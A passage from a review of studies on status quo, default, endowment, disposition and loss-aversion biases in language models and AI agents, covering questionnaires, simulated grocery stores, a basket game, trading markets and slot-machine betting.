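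Six of the questions concern preferences. In one pair, the model first receives $1,000 and chooses between another $500 for certain and an even chance of another $1,000. It then receives $2,000 and chooses between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000. The possible final amounts are the same in both cases, but most people take the certain option in the first and gamble in the second. Larger and newer models gave more human-like answers on these questions. Claude 3 Opus gave mostly human-like answers to four of the six, the smaller Claude 3 Haiku to three and the older Claude 2 to one.

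The other ten questions concern beliefs, such as estimating a probability, and the trend for these was the opposite. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten rationally, while the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash answered five rationally and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two. Bini and colleagues conjecture that training on human feedback teaches models human preferences, while more data and computing power help them find the statistically correct answer.

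Status quo bias and the endowment effect are closer to preferences than to beliefs, so the same trend would make them stronger in better models. The evidence is mixed. In the budget test, GPT-4 was more biased than GPT-4o, which Bini and colleagues class as the smaller model, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet was less biased than its predecessor. Malberg and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's overall bias and its size or general ability.

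The two studies also got different results for Google's models. In Bini and colleagues' tests, Gemini models were 23% less likely than OpenAI's to answer preference questions rationally. In the 2024 benchmark, Gemini models were among the least biased. Both results can be correct, because the benchmark averages across 30 biases, most of which the six preference questions don't test. But a buyer looking for an unbiased model would choose differently depending on which study they read.

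### Recognizing the experiment

A model's familiarity with an experiment may also affect its answers. In the experiments on gpt-oss-120B described earlier, naming the experiment in the prompt produced conformity and framing effects that were otherwise absent or nearly absent. Because those prompts supplied the name, the results don't show whether the model recognizes an experiment without being told.

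A model trained on a study's text may still not reproduce its results. Horton and colleagues consider it almost certain that their models had seen a well-known paper on dividing money, yet without personas the models' choices were very different from those of the paper's human participants. They also checked for memorization in a question about whether a shop may raise the price of snow shovels after a storm. They translated the question into ten languages, changed the product and the setting, and asked GPT-4 for versions meant to produce different answers. Left-wing personas still objected to the higher price more than right-wing ones. These checks make it unlikely that the exact wording drove the answers, but every version kept the structure of the original.

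A model can also treat a question as a possible test without identifying the study. *Sparks of Rationality* prints the reasoning that Qwen3-4B wrote before choosing between receiving $20 and receiving $30. The model wrote that an AI has no preferences and cannot receive money, raised the possibility that the user was testing for that, and returned repeatedly to the answer "indifferent" before settling on $30. If such a simple question prompts this much guessing about the user's intentions, a question about the value of a mug may too. An agent carrying out a purchase has less reason to guess, because it has been told what the purchase is for.

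GPT-4o favored the status quo in a textbook problem but not in newly written ones, possibly because it recognized the textbook problem. Rewording the budget problem to disguise it, while keeping the same personas, options and numbers, would test this explanation.

### What the scores can predict

The evidence suggests that these models don't share the human endowment effect, in which people ask more to sell an item than they would pay to buy it. GPT-4o shows almost no gap between selling and buying prices, and the small models show a reversed one. It is therefore reasonable to predict that telling an agent it owns something will not by itself make the agent reluctant to give it up. The direction of status quo bias depends on the questionnaire, so a prediction is reasonable only for agent tasks that closely resemble the questions.

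Even a correct score would not determine how often the bias changes an agent's choices. Suppose GPT-4's β of 0.931 carried over exactly to an agent task. With two equally good options, GPT-4 would choose the status quo 72% of the time instead of 50%. If the alternative were better by 3 on the same logit scale, it would choose the status quo 11% of the time instead of 5%. An agent could therefore have the predicted bias but rarely show it if most of its decisions have a clearly better option, so a fair test needs options that are close in value.

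Most of these studies include too few models for comparisons across models. With the five models in the budget test, a correlation between measured bias and agent behavior would have to exceed 0.88 to be significant. The benchmark's 20 models would be enough to detect a true correlation of 0.6 only if both measurements were perfectly reliable.

Single answers are unreliable measures of bias, partly because option order affects them. In *CogBias*, three models picked the first-listed answer to opinion questions 77% to 79% of the time, compared with 37% expected by chance. Malberg and colleagues reverse the options in a random half of their tests, but individual tests remain noisy. Simulated random answers scored near zero overall, but individual test scores were on average 0.54 away from zero, so a single vignette provides almost no information about a model.

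A model can also score near zero on bias because it fails to do the task. The smallest Llama model in the benchmark looked unusually unbiased, but it gave no usable answer in a third of the tests. In *Sparks of Rationality*, one version of the Olmo 3 model seemed indifferent between known and unknown odds, but it was mostly choosing based on the order of the options.

Instructions also change the scores, but not reliably. In Bini and colleagues' tests, telling models to think like a rational investor made their answers modestly more rational, but adding further useful information to that instruction did not reduce the biases. In *CogBias*, warnings against mental shortcuts lowered accuracy by 4.4 percentage points on a set of judgment questions that covers status quo bias. A developer who adds such a warning to an agent's instructions cannot assume it will reduce bias even on a questionnaire.

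## Preselected options in agents that shop and play games

The agent experiments closest to status quo bias preselect one option and count how often the agent keeps it. The method works well on people. As a standard example of a nudge, *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) cites a study in which automatic enrollment in US retirement plans raised participation among new hires from 49% to 86%. A nudge is a way of presenting options that shifts behavior without removing any of them or changing the incentives. A "best seller" label is another example.

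### A grocery store with products already selected

Halimeh and colleagues rebuilt an online grocery store from an earlier experiment on people and sent browser agents to shop in it. The researchers told each agent that the user was planning a meal for friends and was missing a few products. They asked it to learn about the products and select the one it preferred in each category, but gave no budget, dietary needs or other grounds for choosing. The store had six categories, including tomatoes, milk and pasta, and each offered two products side by side with a picture and a short description. After choosing, the agent checked its selections on a summary page and confirmed them.

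The store has three versions. The neutral version preselects nothing. The default version preselects one product in each category, which the agent buys unless it clicks on the other. The label version also preselects nothing, but labels one product as having the highest customer satisfaction in its category. Each product in a pair is the target, meaning the preselected or labeled product, in half of the episodes. As in the exchange test, this cancels out preferences for particular products, so if agents buy the target more than 50% of the time, the excess must come from the nudge.

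Halimeh and colleagues tested a larger and a smaller model from each of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each model ran 600 episodes, 100 for every combination of store version and reasoning setting. Models write intermediate text before acting when reasoning is set to high, but mostly don't when it is off. In total, the six models completed 3,600 episodes and made 21,600 product choices.

In the neutral store, agents chose the target about 50% of the time. When the target was preselected, they kept it about 92% of the time with reasoning off and 86% with high reasoning. The label had a larger effect, and with it the rate at which agents chose the target rose from 96% with reasoning off to 98% with high reasoning.

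Each product is the default in half of the episodes, so the exchange effect used earlier equals twice the keep rate minus one. It is 0.84 with reasoning off and 0.72 with high reasoning, compared with 0.79 for Knetsch's students. Failed clicks probably explain little of the effect, since agents in the neutral store had to click on a product in every category to finish.

The pooled figures conceal large differences between models. The label figures for the two Gemini models below follow from the published regression coefficients.

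| Model | Kept default, reasoning off | Kept default, high reasoning | Followed label, reasoning off | Followed label, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 84% | 73% | 100% | 99% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 89% | 88% | 91% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | 48% | 98% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 93% | 88% | 83% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 99% | 97% | 100% |

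With high reasoning, Gemini 3.5 Flash shopped as if the store had preselected nothing, while Claude Haiku 4.5 kept almost every default. Most of the pooled decline comes from Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4. The models still rank in much the same order in both settings, with a correlation of 0.83 between the two default columns. This suggests that the tendency to keep defaults is a fairly stable difference between models, although six models is a very small sample.

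Halimeh and colleagues explain why the effects of defaults and labels moved in opposite directions with dual-process theory, which divides human thinking into a fast, automatic system and a slow, deliberate one. In theory, deliberation weakens a default because defaults work on the fast system, and it strengthens a label because labels work only if the reader thinks about them.

To check that the reasoning setting changes how much a model deliberates, they also asked each model to count letters in words, some of them invented. Accuracy rose from 80% with reasoning off to 99% with high reasoning, but the gains in counting don't match the changes in shopping. GPT-5.4-mini improved most at counting, by 63 percentage points, and its default rate fell by one point. Gemini 3.5 Flash improved by about one point at counting, and its default rate fell by 36. Both Claude models counted perfectly in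 both settings, largely because they spelled out the words in their visible answers even with reasoning off, so the setting may have changed little for them.

A simpler explanation for the label result is that reasoning may make models better at shopping. An agent choosing between two similar products for someone else has good reason to buy the one that satisfied more customers, and reasoning may help a model use that information more reliably.

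The experiment included no separate questions for the models apart from the letter counting. It shows a default effect in agents but doesn't test whether a questionnaire could have predicted it, so it is unknown whether a vignette about preselected groceries would have singled out Gemini 3.5 Flash.

### Decision models that generate no text

Models can show a strong default effect without writing out reasoning. In *Nudging Decision Models*, Kaltenpoth, Bösch and colleagues (2026) ran a similar version of the store with three decision models, which read text but write none. A decision model receives a list of options and returns a probability for each. At every step, the program gave the model the visible page text, its past actions and the page's clickable elements, then clicked the element with the highest probability.

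| Decision model | Kept default | Followed label |
|---|---|---|
| Jev (TypeSafe AI) | 99.9% | 82% |
| d1 (Liquid AI) | 99.4% | 96% |
| Decision-1 (Microsoft) | 97.5% | 75% |

In the neutral store, the three models chose the target 47% to 49% of the time. All three responded more to the default than to the label, which Kaltenpoth and colleagues take as the pattern dual-process theory predicts for automatic processing. However, the text-generating agents responded more to the label than to the default even with reasoning off (96% versus 92%), so a lack of reasoning can't fully explain the pattern. Kaltenpoth and colleagues also caution that the task text and software differed slightly between the two experiments.

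The design may also favor the default because an agent can keep a preselected product by moving on to the next category, but has to click on a labeled product to buy it. A general tendency to move on would therefore raise the rate at which agents keep preselected products, but not the rate at which they buy labeled ones.

These rates are also a poor measure of how strongly a default influences a model. Suppose a model assigns a 51% probability to moving on and 49% to clicking on the other product. The program always executes the most probable option, so the agent will keep the default every time. The model's probabilities would be a finer measure, and researchers could collect them for multiple-choice vignettes too. Kaltenpoth and colleagues did not give the models such a questionnaire, so this experiment, too, shows only that the effect is present.

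### A default that affects the score

In the grocery store, the agent's choice of tomatoes has no consequences. In *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025) used a game in which a poor choice loses points. They adapted it from an experiment by Callaway, Hardy and Griffiths, whose human participants provide the comparison.

The player sees a table with two or five baskets and two or five types of prize. Each basket holds between zero and ten prizes of each type. The player knows how many points each type is worth, and these values add up to 30, but the table hides how many prizes each basket holds. After revealing as many cells as it wants, the player selects a basket and earns the total value of its prizes, minus 2 points for each cell revealed. A language model plays by calling tools to reveal a cell, select a basket, or accept or decline a default.

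In half of the games, the player is offered a default basket before revealing anything. The default is the basket with the most prizes in total, and the offer truthfully states that this basket is worth the most when the prizes are equally valuable. How good the default is depends on the prize values, which the player can see.

For example, suppose basket 1 holds three A prizes and nine B prizes, while basket 2 holds seven A prizes and four B prizes. Basket 1 is the default because it holds more prizes, 12 to basket 2's 11. If each A prize is worth 16 points and each B prize 14, the default is worth 174 points and basket 2 is worth 168. If each A prize is worth 29 points and each B prize 1, the default is worth 96 points and basket 2 is worth 207. With such unequal values, a sensible player would spend 4 points to reveal how many A prizes each basket holds.

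Without a default offer, people chose the basket that would have been the default 51% of the time, and most models came close to that. With the offer, people ended up with the default 88% of the time. GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, o3-Mini and Claude 3 Haiku did so every time, and GPT-3.5 Turbo did so 99% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro did so about 90% of the time, which was not significantly different from people.

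Gemini 1.5 Pro reached that figure although it always declined the initial offer when its prompt included no examples of human play. It could still select the same basket later, so its accept and decline calls alone would have made it look unaffected by the default.

Cherep and colleagues also recorded how players searched for information in games without an offer. GPT-3.5 Turbo almost always selected a basket without revealing anything. GPT-4o Mini often revealed cells in multiples of five, apparently uncovering whole rows or columns, and spent so many points that it earned less than it would have by selecting at random. The other models searched more like people. Giving models twelve examples of human games made a few of them search in a more human way, but they were still sensitive to nudges.

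The default largely erased these differences in earnings. Random selection earns 150 points on average, and optimal play earns 183.6.

| Player | Average points without a default | Average points with a default |
|---|---|---|
| People | 160.9 | 174.9 |
| GPT-4o | 162.7 | 179.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 163.0 | 178.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 159.6 | 175.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 146.5 | 179.0 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 143.0 | 179.5 |

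A player that accepts every default earns about 179.5 points, which is 88% of the possible gain over random selection. People accepted fewer defaults and achieved 74% of the possible gain, although their scores did not differ significantly from the models'. The game mostly rewards accepting the default, and a model that searches as badly as GPT-4o Mini does much better by accepting than by playing on.

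The high acceptance rates therefore don't show that the models chose badly overall, but several models did ignore relevant information, since a model that accepts every offer cannot be taking the prize values into account. The journal version of the paper, *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, acknowledges that accepting can raise payoffs on average but argues that a well-calibrated player should still consider how attractive the basket is. A better measure of bias would be how much acceptance falls as the prize values become more unequal.

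### Suggestions that cost points

Another version of the game shows more clearly that agents can lose points by following a nudge. In this version, the program suggests a random basket and reveals its largest number of prizes for free. When the suggestion came at the start, people took it 37% of the time, and the models took it 62% to 99% of the time. Without a suggestion, GPT-4o and people both earned about 171 points. With an early suggestion, people earned 172 points and no model earned more than 159.

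The program could also suggest a new basket after the player had selected one. This is a closer test of status quo bias, because the player already has a choice to keep. People switched to the new basket 34% of the time, and most models switched significantly more often. Gemini 1.5 Flash (13%) and o3-Mini (15%) switched less often than people. GPT-4o accepted every default basket but switched away from its own selection more often than people did.

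Attachment to the current state would explain only the first behavior, while deference to whatever the program recommends would explain both. The game's instructions call the default the "recommended basket", which encourages deference. Cherep and colleagues suggest sycophancy as a possible cause, and models that learn from human feedback may well treat a recommendation as something the user wants them to follow. The grocery store preselects a product without recommending it in words, so an agent would be deferring there only if it read the preselection as advice.

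In the basket game too, more reasoning does not reliably make models less susceptible to defaults. o3-Mini, which OpenAI trained to reason before answering, accepted every default, and the newer GPT-5 Mini accepted 99%. In the journal version, greater thinking effort can bring recent models closer to human sensitivity, but according to its abstract, the improvement is inconsistent and requires a lot of computation. Dolan (2026), in *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans*, reports the researchers' estimate that robust agents could cost 30 to 100 times as much to run as standard ones.

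The only questions the models answered before playing the basket game were a quiz on its rules. No questionnaire measured their status quo bias, so the game does not test whether questionnaire scores predict behavior either.

### Nudges in a realistic store

If agents follow nudges mainly when they have no better reason to choose, the effect should grow as the options become more alike. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) provides data on this. Its software, ABxLab, can alter each page of a shopping website before the agent reads it, for example by changing a price or inserting a line such as "This product is a best seller!" The agent starts with two product pages open in separate tabs and is told to add the best product to the cart. No product is preselected, so the experiment covers nudges and ordinary product information but not defaults.

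Cherep and colleagues tested 17 models on pairs of similar products, using ten nudges. Ratings had the largest effect. In 14 of the models, a higher rating raised a product's chance of being chosen by 34 to 81 percentage points. A lower price raised it by 15 to 34 points in the 13 models where price had a significant effect. When the two products had equal ratings, price often became the main influence. Its effect rose from 30 to 93 points for Llama 4 Maverick and from 15 to 83 for OpenAI's o3.

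These large effects are not necessarily biases. An agent told to buy the best product may reasonably choose the better-rated one every time, even when the difference is small. People choose less consistently, and that alone makes the average effects smaller for them.

The effects of the nudges followed the same pattern. The table shows how much the nudges raised an agent's chance of choosing the nudged product, in percentage points.

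| Model | Original pairs | Equal ratings | Equal ratings and prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31 | 34 | 62 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 37 | 44 | 56 |
| GPT-5 | 13 | 22 | 53 |
| o3 | 8 | 19 | 48 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 1 | −2 | 0 |

Nudges had a modest effect on GPT-5 and o3 when the models could choose based on ratings and prices, and decided about half of their choices when they couldn't. GPT-4.1 Nano looks resistant to nudges only because it almost always chose the product it viewed first. Some of the nudges were also real benefits, such as free shipping or a second item free, which an agent has good reason to prefer.

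Cherep and colleagues gave 30 people the original pairs, and a nudge raised an option's chance of being chosen by about 10 percentage points. This effect was smaller than for GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4 and about the same as for o3. The people never saw the pairs with equal ratings and prices, so there is no human comparison for the largest effects in the table.

Agents are sometimes about as susceptible as people. *SusBench* (2025) inserted dark patterns (designs that manipulate users) into websites. People avoided them 67.5% of the time, and the five agents did so 62.4% to 68.3% of the time.

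The clearest evidence about indifference comes from a further experiment on six of the ABxLab models, in which the prompt described the user. The effect of an expert endorsement almost disappeared when the prompt said that the user didn't trust expert recommendations, while the agents followed the endorsement almost every time when it said that the user valued them highly. The instruction evidently outweighed the endorsement, so at least part of the original effect came from having no instruction about what mattered. Like the other experiments, this one included no questionnaire about the bias, so it tests whether the bias is present but not whether a questionnaire would predict it.

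### Indifference or a real pull

An agent in the grocery store could be keeping the preselected option out of indifference, one of the reasonable grounds for inertia discussed earlier. The user has expressed no preference, so if two kinds of pasta are equally good, keeping the preselected one is no worse than switching.

The 50% rate in the neutral store does not show whether the agents prefer some products to others. With counterbalancing, the rate would be 50% if the agents were indifferent, but also if they all strongly preferred the same product in each pair. If they are indifferent, a default only breaks ties, but if they have strong preferences, always keeping the default means giving up the preferred product half the time. The experimenters could tell these cases apart by counting how often agents choose each product in the neutral store. If 95% of them choose one kind of coffee there,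 but most keep the other kind when the store preselects it, the default is overriding a preference.

Indifference also affects how to interpret the results on reasoning. With high reasoning, Gemini 3.5 Flash may have chosen one product because of something like a detail in its description, even when the other was preselected. That would reduce the default effect to zero, but it would not improve the purchase if the products were equally good for the user.

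Like the sweetened swap described earlier, a default that is clearly worse for the user would distinguish a bias toward defaults from indifference between the options. For example, the prompt might say that the user wants the cheapest option while the store preselects a more expensive one. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) uses a default that is worse for the user in another way, a prechecked box on a subscription form that gives consent to share personal information for advertising. Few users would be indifferent to that, though an agent might need to know that its user cares about privacy.

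The closest test of whether questionnaires predict behavior comes from combining separate studies. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both played the basket game and answered Horton and colleagues' questionnaire about the road-safety budget. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was far more biased toward the status quo on the questionnaire. In the game, however, GPT-4o ended up with the default every time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 90% of the time, so anyone who had used the questionnaire to choose the model less likely to follow defaults would have chosen the wrong one. Two models are far too few to estimate a correlation, and the questionnaire used personas while the game used a recommendation.

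The grocery store would allow a much closer comparison. Researchers could describe the same product pairs in a vignette, state which product is already selected, and ask the same six models what they would buy. With six models, the correlation between answers and purchases would have to exceed 0.81 to be significant. They could also check the vignette by varying the reasoning setting. If the vignette measures the same tendency as the store, high reasoning should nearly eliminate the default effect in Gemini 3.5 Flash's answers and leave Claude Haiku 4.5's almost unchanged.

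## Agents that hold assets in simulated markets

Agents in the grocery store and the basket game had no history with the products they chose. A trading agent buys a share, sees its price change over many rounds, and decides in each round whether to sell. Leaving taxes aside, two agents that hold the same share at the same market price have the same reasons to sell it, whatever each paid. If the purchase price still affects the decision, the agent has a bias that a single purchase cannot reveal.

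### Selling winners and keeping losers

The disposition effect is a bias of this kind. Malberg and colleagues credit Shefrin and Statman with first describing it in 1985 and tracing it to a dislike of turning a paper loss into a real one. Economists usually measure it as

disposition effect = share of gains realized − share of losses realized

where realizing a gain or loss means selling the asset. Suppose an agent holds ten stocks, six of them above their purchase price and four below, and sells three winners and one loser. It has realized 3/6 of its gains and 1/4 of its losses, so the disposition effect is 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25. If it had sold three winners and two losers, both shares would be 0.50 and the effect would be zero, even though it sold more winners than losers. Using shares prevents a rising market, in which most holdings are winners, from looking like a bias.

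Odean proposed this measure in a study of US investors' trades from 1987 to 1993. Even in people, the size of the effect depends on the setting. *Corporate transparency and the disposition effect* (2026) reviews later work in which the effect was about 35% smaller when trades and holdings were public, and weaker for a stock when the investor's whole portfolio was in profit.

Loss aversion could explain both the disposition effect and the endowment effect, but the endowment effect depends on owning an item, while the disposition effect depends on the price paid for it. Suppose an agent would pay $10 for a share but won't sell it for less than $12 once it owns it. At a market price of $11, it keeps the share whether it originally paid $8 or $14, so it realizes neither gains nor losses and shows no disposition effect. An agent with a disposition effect would sell the share that cost $8 and keep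 the one that cost $14. The two effects may also occur with different kinds of goods. Kahneman and colleagues expected no endowment effect for goods that people hold only to resell, but investors show the disposition effect with such goods.

Selling winners can also be sensible if an agent expects prices to return to an earlier level, so researchers have to separate the effect of the purchase price from that of the agent's expectations about future prices.

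### A market with a known value

Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, tried to do this in a simulated market adapted from a classic experiment on people. In most of their markets, 20 agents run on the same model. Each starts with 100 units of cash and four shares, and trades for 20 rounds after three practice rounds. Cash earns 5% per round, and a share pays a dividend of 0.4 or 1.0 with equal probability. At the end, the program buys back every share for 14.

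With these numbers, a share is worth 14 in every round. It pays 0.7 on average, a 5% return on 14, which is the same return that cash earns. The agents' instructions state this value and tell them to maximize their final wealth.

In each round, an agent sees recent prices and its own holdings, and updates two text files of plans and lessons that carry over to later rounds. It then forecasts prices up to ten rounds ahead, earning extra cash for accurate forecasts, and places orders. The program sets the price at which the most shares change hands. Ouyang and Sui tested 14 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 3, and also ran markets that mixed two models.

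They then fitted a regression of this form:

Sell = β·Gain + δ·Forecast + fixed effects + error

Sell is 1 if the agent offers to sell more shares than it offers to buy in a round. Gain is 1 if the last market price was above the agent's average purchase price. Forecast is the average of the agent's price forecasts. The fixed effects remove stable differences between agents and, in the fuller versions, between rounds and between markets. The coefficient β is the change in the probability of selling when the agent is in profit.

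| Differences removed | Forecasts included | Effect of being in profit (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Between agents | No | 5.0 |
| Between agents, rounds and markets | No | 3.9 |
| Between agents | Yes | 1.6 |
| Between agents, rounds and markets | Yes | 3.3 |

This disposition effect is small, although Ouyang and Sui call it pronounced. With an effect of 3.3 points, an agent that would sell in 40% of rounds when it is not in profit would sell in about 43% when it is in profit. The estimate is also less certain than one would expect from 60,850 observations, because they come from roughly 3,000 market rounds. All the agents in a market face the same price, so their decisions are not independent. The reported standard errors allow for repeated decisions by one agent but not for this dependence between agents.

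A more serious problem is that being in profit often means that the share is overpriced. Ouyang and Sui set the purchase price of the four starting shares at 14, so an agent that has never bought any more counts as in profit whenever the price is above 14. Even an agent that ignored its purchase price would have good reason to sell at 16, because the program will buy the share back at 14. Including the forecasts only partly solves this, because an agent may expect the price to rise to 17 and still think 16 is too much for a share worth 14.

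A better comparison would be between agents in the same market and round. If the price is 15, agents that paid 13 and agents that paid 17 face the same opportunity, so a difference in how often they sell would be stronger evidence that the purchase price matters. This comparison could be made by adding a separate fixed effect for every round of every market to the same regression.

The experiment can't measure the endowment effect, because every agent starts with the same portfolio. An exchange test would start half the agents with shares and the other half with cash of equal value.

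### Whether prices near 14 contradict the bias

An earlier experiment with almost the same market seems to show the opposite. In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) ran three 30-round markets of 20 agents for each of six models, and 19 markets with people. The models generally traded close to the share's value and were much less prone to bubbles than people. The mean squared error of the price was 0.54 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.79 for GPT-4o, so their typical errors were less than one unit. The average price in the human markets had a mean squared error of 429.8, or a typical error of about 21 units.

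These accurate prices are compatible with a disposition effect. Agents that sell as soon as the price rises push it back down, so the bias could even help keep prices near 14. When Ouyang and Sui instructed agents to show a disposition effect, the price (apparently the average) fell from 16.96 to 15.22, but the difference was not significant.

Accurate prices also make the disposition effect hard to detect, because nobody has a gain or a loss if the price never leaves 14. In Ouyang and Sui's markets, DeepSeek V3 kept the price within a few hundredths of 14, so that model can have contributed very little to the estimated effect. Ouyang and Sui say the bias persists across all their models, but their regression pools the models and gives no separate estimate for each.

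The DeepSeek agents' portfolios also stayed equal in value throughout. Since dividends vary, agents with different numbers of shares would soon have had different totals, so these agents probably traded very little. When no buyer's offer meets a seller's, the program reports the midpoint between the best offers as the price. Agents that bid 13, ask 15 and keep everything therefore produce a perfect price of 14. Not trading costs the agents nothing, though someone looking only at their holdings might call it an extreme status quo bias.

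The two studies' price results conflict. In Ouyang and Sui's single-model markets, the mean squared error was 18.5 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 27.6 for GPT-4o, which correspond to typical errors of about four and five units. Henning and colleagues found errors of less than one unit for models with the same names. The number of rounds and the instructions differed, and Henning and colleagues ran only three markets per model, so the reason for the conflict is unclear. Even the worst bubbles in Ouyang and Sui's markets, from Llama 3.1 70B, had a mean squared error of 114, about a quarter of the human figure.

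Outcomes can also vary when the design stays the same. Henning and colleagues ran three markets that mixed all six models. Prices stayed near 14 in two of them, while the third had a noticeable bubble. A questionnaire score could therefore appear to predict behavior well in one version of this market and poorly in another.

### Agents trading in real markets

Agents now also trade at real market prices, sometimes with real money. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) describe two groups of agents that their own company operated.

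In one study, 3,505 accounts, all running on the same Qwen3 model, traded cryptocurrency tokens for 21 days with their users' money. Of 908 agents that bought on a launch day, only 82 still held their tokens when Barton and colleagues checked, and 89% of those were at a loss. This could reflect the disposition effect, the tendency to sell winners and keep losers, but the median account ended with about half of its starting value, so most tokens were probably losing money whether agents kept them or not. Calculating the effect would also require the gains and losses of the 826 agents that no longer held their tokens.

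In the other group, hundreds of agents traded cryptocurrency contracts at live prices, mostly with simulated money. They held a position for a median of 2.05 hours, compared with 2.18 hours for a matched sample of human traders, so there is no sign that the agents were generally slower to close their positions.

Their results do not look like a disposition effect either. About 43% of positions could have gained at least 3% within 24 hours of opening, and almost half of those closed at a loss. Positions that agents held for more than a day had a median return of 0.23%, while those they closed within an hour lost 0.15%. Traders who hold on to losing positions would tend to have worse returns on the positions they keep longer.

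However, neither result measures how agents respond to gains and losses. The 24-hour window is much longer than the median holding time, so some agents may have sold before the price rose. Many agents also chose in advance the prices at which they would take a profit or cut a loss, and a nearby loss limit closes a losing position early.

Users' settings explained much of the behavior. Users chose levels from 1 to 5 for risk, trading frequency, holding style and other habits. Each extra level of risk raised leverage (borrowing to take a larger position) by about 0.4 times the agent's own stake. Stable differences between agents accounted for 60% of the variation in leverage. Nearly all the active agents ran on one model, so a questionnaire given to that model without users' settings could not have predicted those differences.

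Barton and colleagues also replayed recorded market situations three times each to different models, without the option of staying out of the market. Claude Fable 5 changed its choice of asset or direction between replays in 35% of situations, and two Qwen3.7 models did so in about 90% to 95%. Several trades may be equally reasonable, so changing is not necessarily a mistake. But a single trade, like a single vignette, is a very unreliable measure of a model's tendencies.

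### Giving agents a described trait

Researchers can also write a bias into an agent's instructions and check whether the agent acts on it. This doesn't show whether the model has the bias without those instructions.

Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents*, created 32 agents that traded five US stocks at 2024 prices. Each agent traded either on price trends or on companies' accounts, and every ten trading days it reviewed its results and could switch to the other style. Half the agents had strong loss aversion and half weak, and they varied three other traits and the starting style in the same way. Loss aversion should make an agent less willing to switch after a bad period.

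For each period after which an agent kept its style, Li and colleagues recorded how much its return had dropped from the previous period, or zero if it had not dropped. They averaged these numbers to get the agent's score, then compared every strongly loss-averse agent with every weakly loss-averse one.

| Model | Pairs in which the strongly loss-averse agent scored higher |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 84% |
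| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 79% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 79% |
| DeepSeek | 76% |
| GPT-4o-mini, no traits assigned | 52% |

Ties count as half, so 50% means no difference. The effect was significant in all four models. For the last row, Li and colleagues removed the traits and divided the agents into random groups, which shows that the method does not produce a difference by itself.

The agents may have been following instructions, since the description of strong loss aversion tells the agent to postpone major switches after losses, which is almost exactly what the score is meant to measure. The other traits, such as following the majority, carried over into behavior much less reliably, with significant effects in only 2 of 12 tests.

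The score is also an imperfect measure of staying after a loss. If an agent's return falls from 5% to 3%, the score counts two points even though the agent made money in both periods. The assigned traits also guided daily trading, so the two groups could earn different returns, which enter the score directly. A simpler measure would be how often each group switched after losing money.

The same description tells agents to take profits early and hold on to losing investments, a pattern called the disposition effect. The program recorded each agent's purchase prices and trades, so Li and colleagues could have calculated the shares of gains and losses that agents realized, but they analyzed only style switching.

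A similar prompt changes questionnaire answers. In *Large Language Models as Calibrated Measurement Instruments for Behavioral Parameters*, Yee and Koh (2026) used one-shot gambles to estimate loss aversion, the factor by which a loss outweighs an equal gain, in four models, including GPT-4o-mini. The estimates ranged from 1.12 to 1.90 at baseline, compared with about 2.25 in people, and reached 3.00 when the prompt described a loss-averse investor. An instruction can therefore raise loss aversion in both answers and actions, which fits the within-model claim but does not support the between-model claim.

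### Betting from a running balance

Questionnaires on loss aversion usually offer a single gamble, so they can't show how a model responds to money it has already lost. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025), six models played a slot machine with a starting balance of $100. The machine paid three times the bet 30% of the time, so each bet lost 10% on average. A model that knew the odds and was maximizing its expected balance would not play.

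When Lee and colleagues fixed the bet at $10, the models went bankrupt in 0% to 3.1% of games. When the models could bet $5 to $100 each round, they went bankrupt in 5% to 72% of games. After a loss, the share of their balance that they bet rose by an average of 58% with variable bets, compared with 10% with fixed bets.

Part of that rise is mechanical, because an agent that loses $10 of its $100 and bets $10 again has raised its bet from 10% to 11% of its balance. Decreases also count as zero in the average, so an agent that varied its bets at random would seem to raise them. The average increase after a win was 28%, so the models did not raise their bets only to recover losses.

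Another experiment, with Llama 3.1 8B, shows more clearly that being able to change the bet during the game matters. The model went bankrupt in 2% of games when the bet was fixed at $70, in 5% when it chose a bet of up to $70 once and had to keep it, and in 85% when it could choose again every round, up to the same limit. It usually stopped after its first loss when the bet was fixed, but played about 16 rounds when it could choose every round.

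GPT-4o-mini went bankrupt more often when it could bet up to $70 than when it had to bet exactly $70, even though it usually bet only $15 to $20 when it had the choice. Lee and colleagues conclude that the danger lies in choosing a new bet after a loss, but smaller bets may also have made it easier to keep playing a losing game. In either case, a question about one bet would not measure most of the risk, which comes from later rounds.

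Lee and colleagues also gave the models a choice between leaving with their money and three losing investments with different levels of risk. Asking a model to set its own profit goal raised bankruptcies from about 19% to 36%. It also increased the share of games in which the model raised its target partway through, from 11% to 17% up to almost half, so a model that states a stopping point may not stop there.

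None of this separates the effect of past losses from the effect of having little money left. A researcher could compare an agent whose balance has fallen from $100 to $60 with one that starts at $60, under the same rules and with the same number of rounds left. If the two bet differently, the loss itself affects betting.

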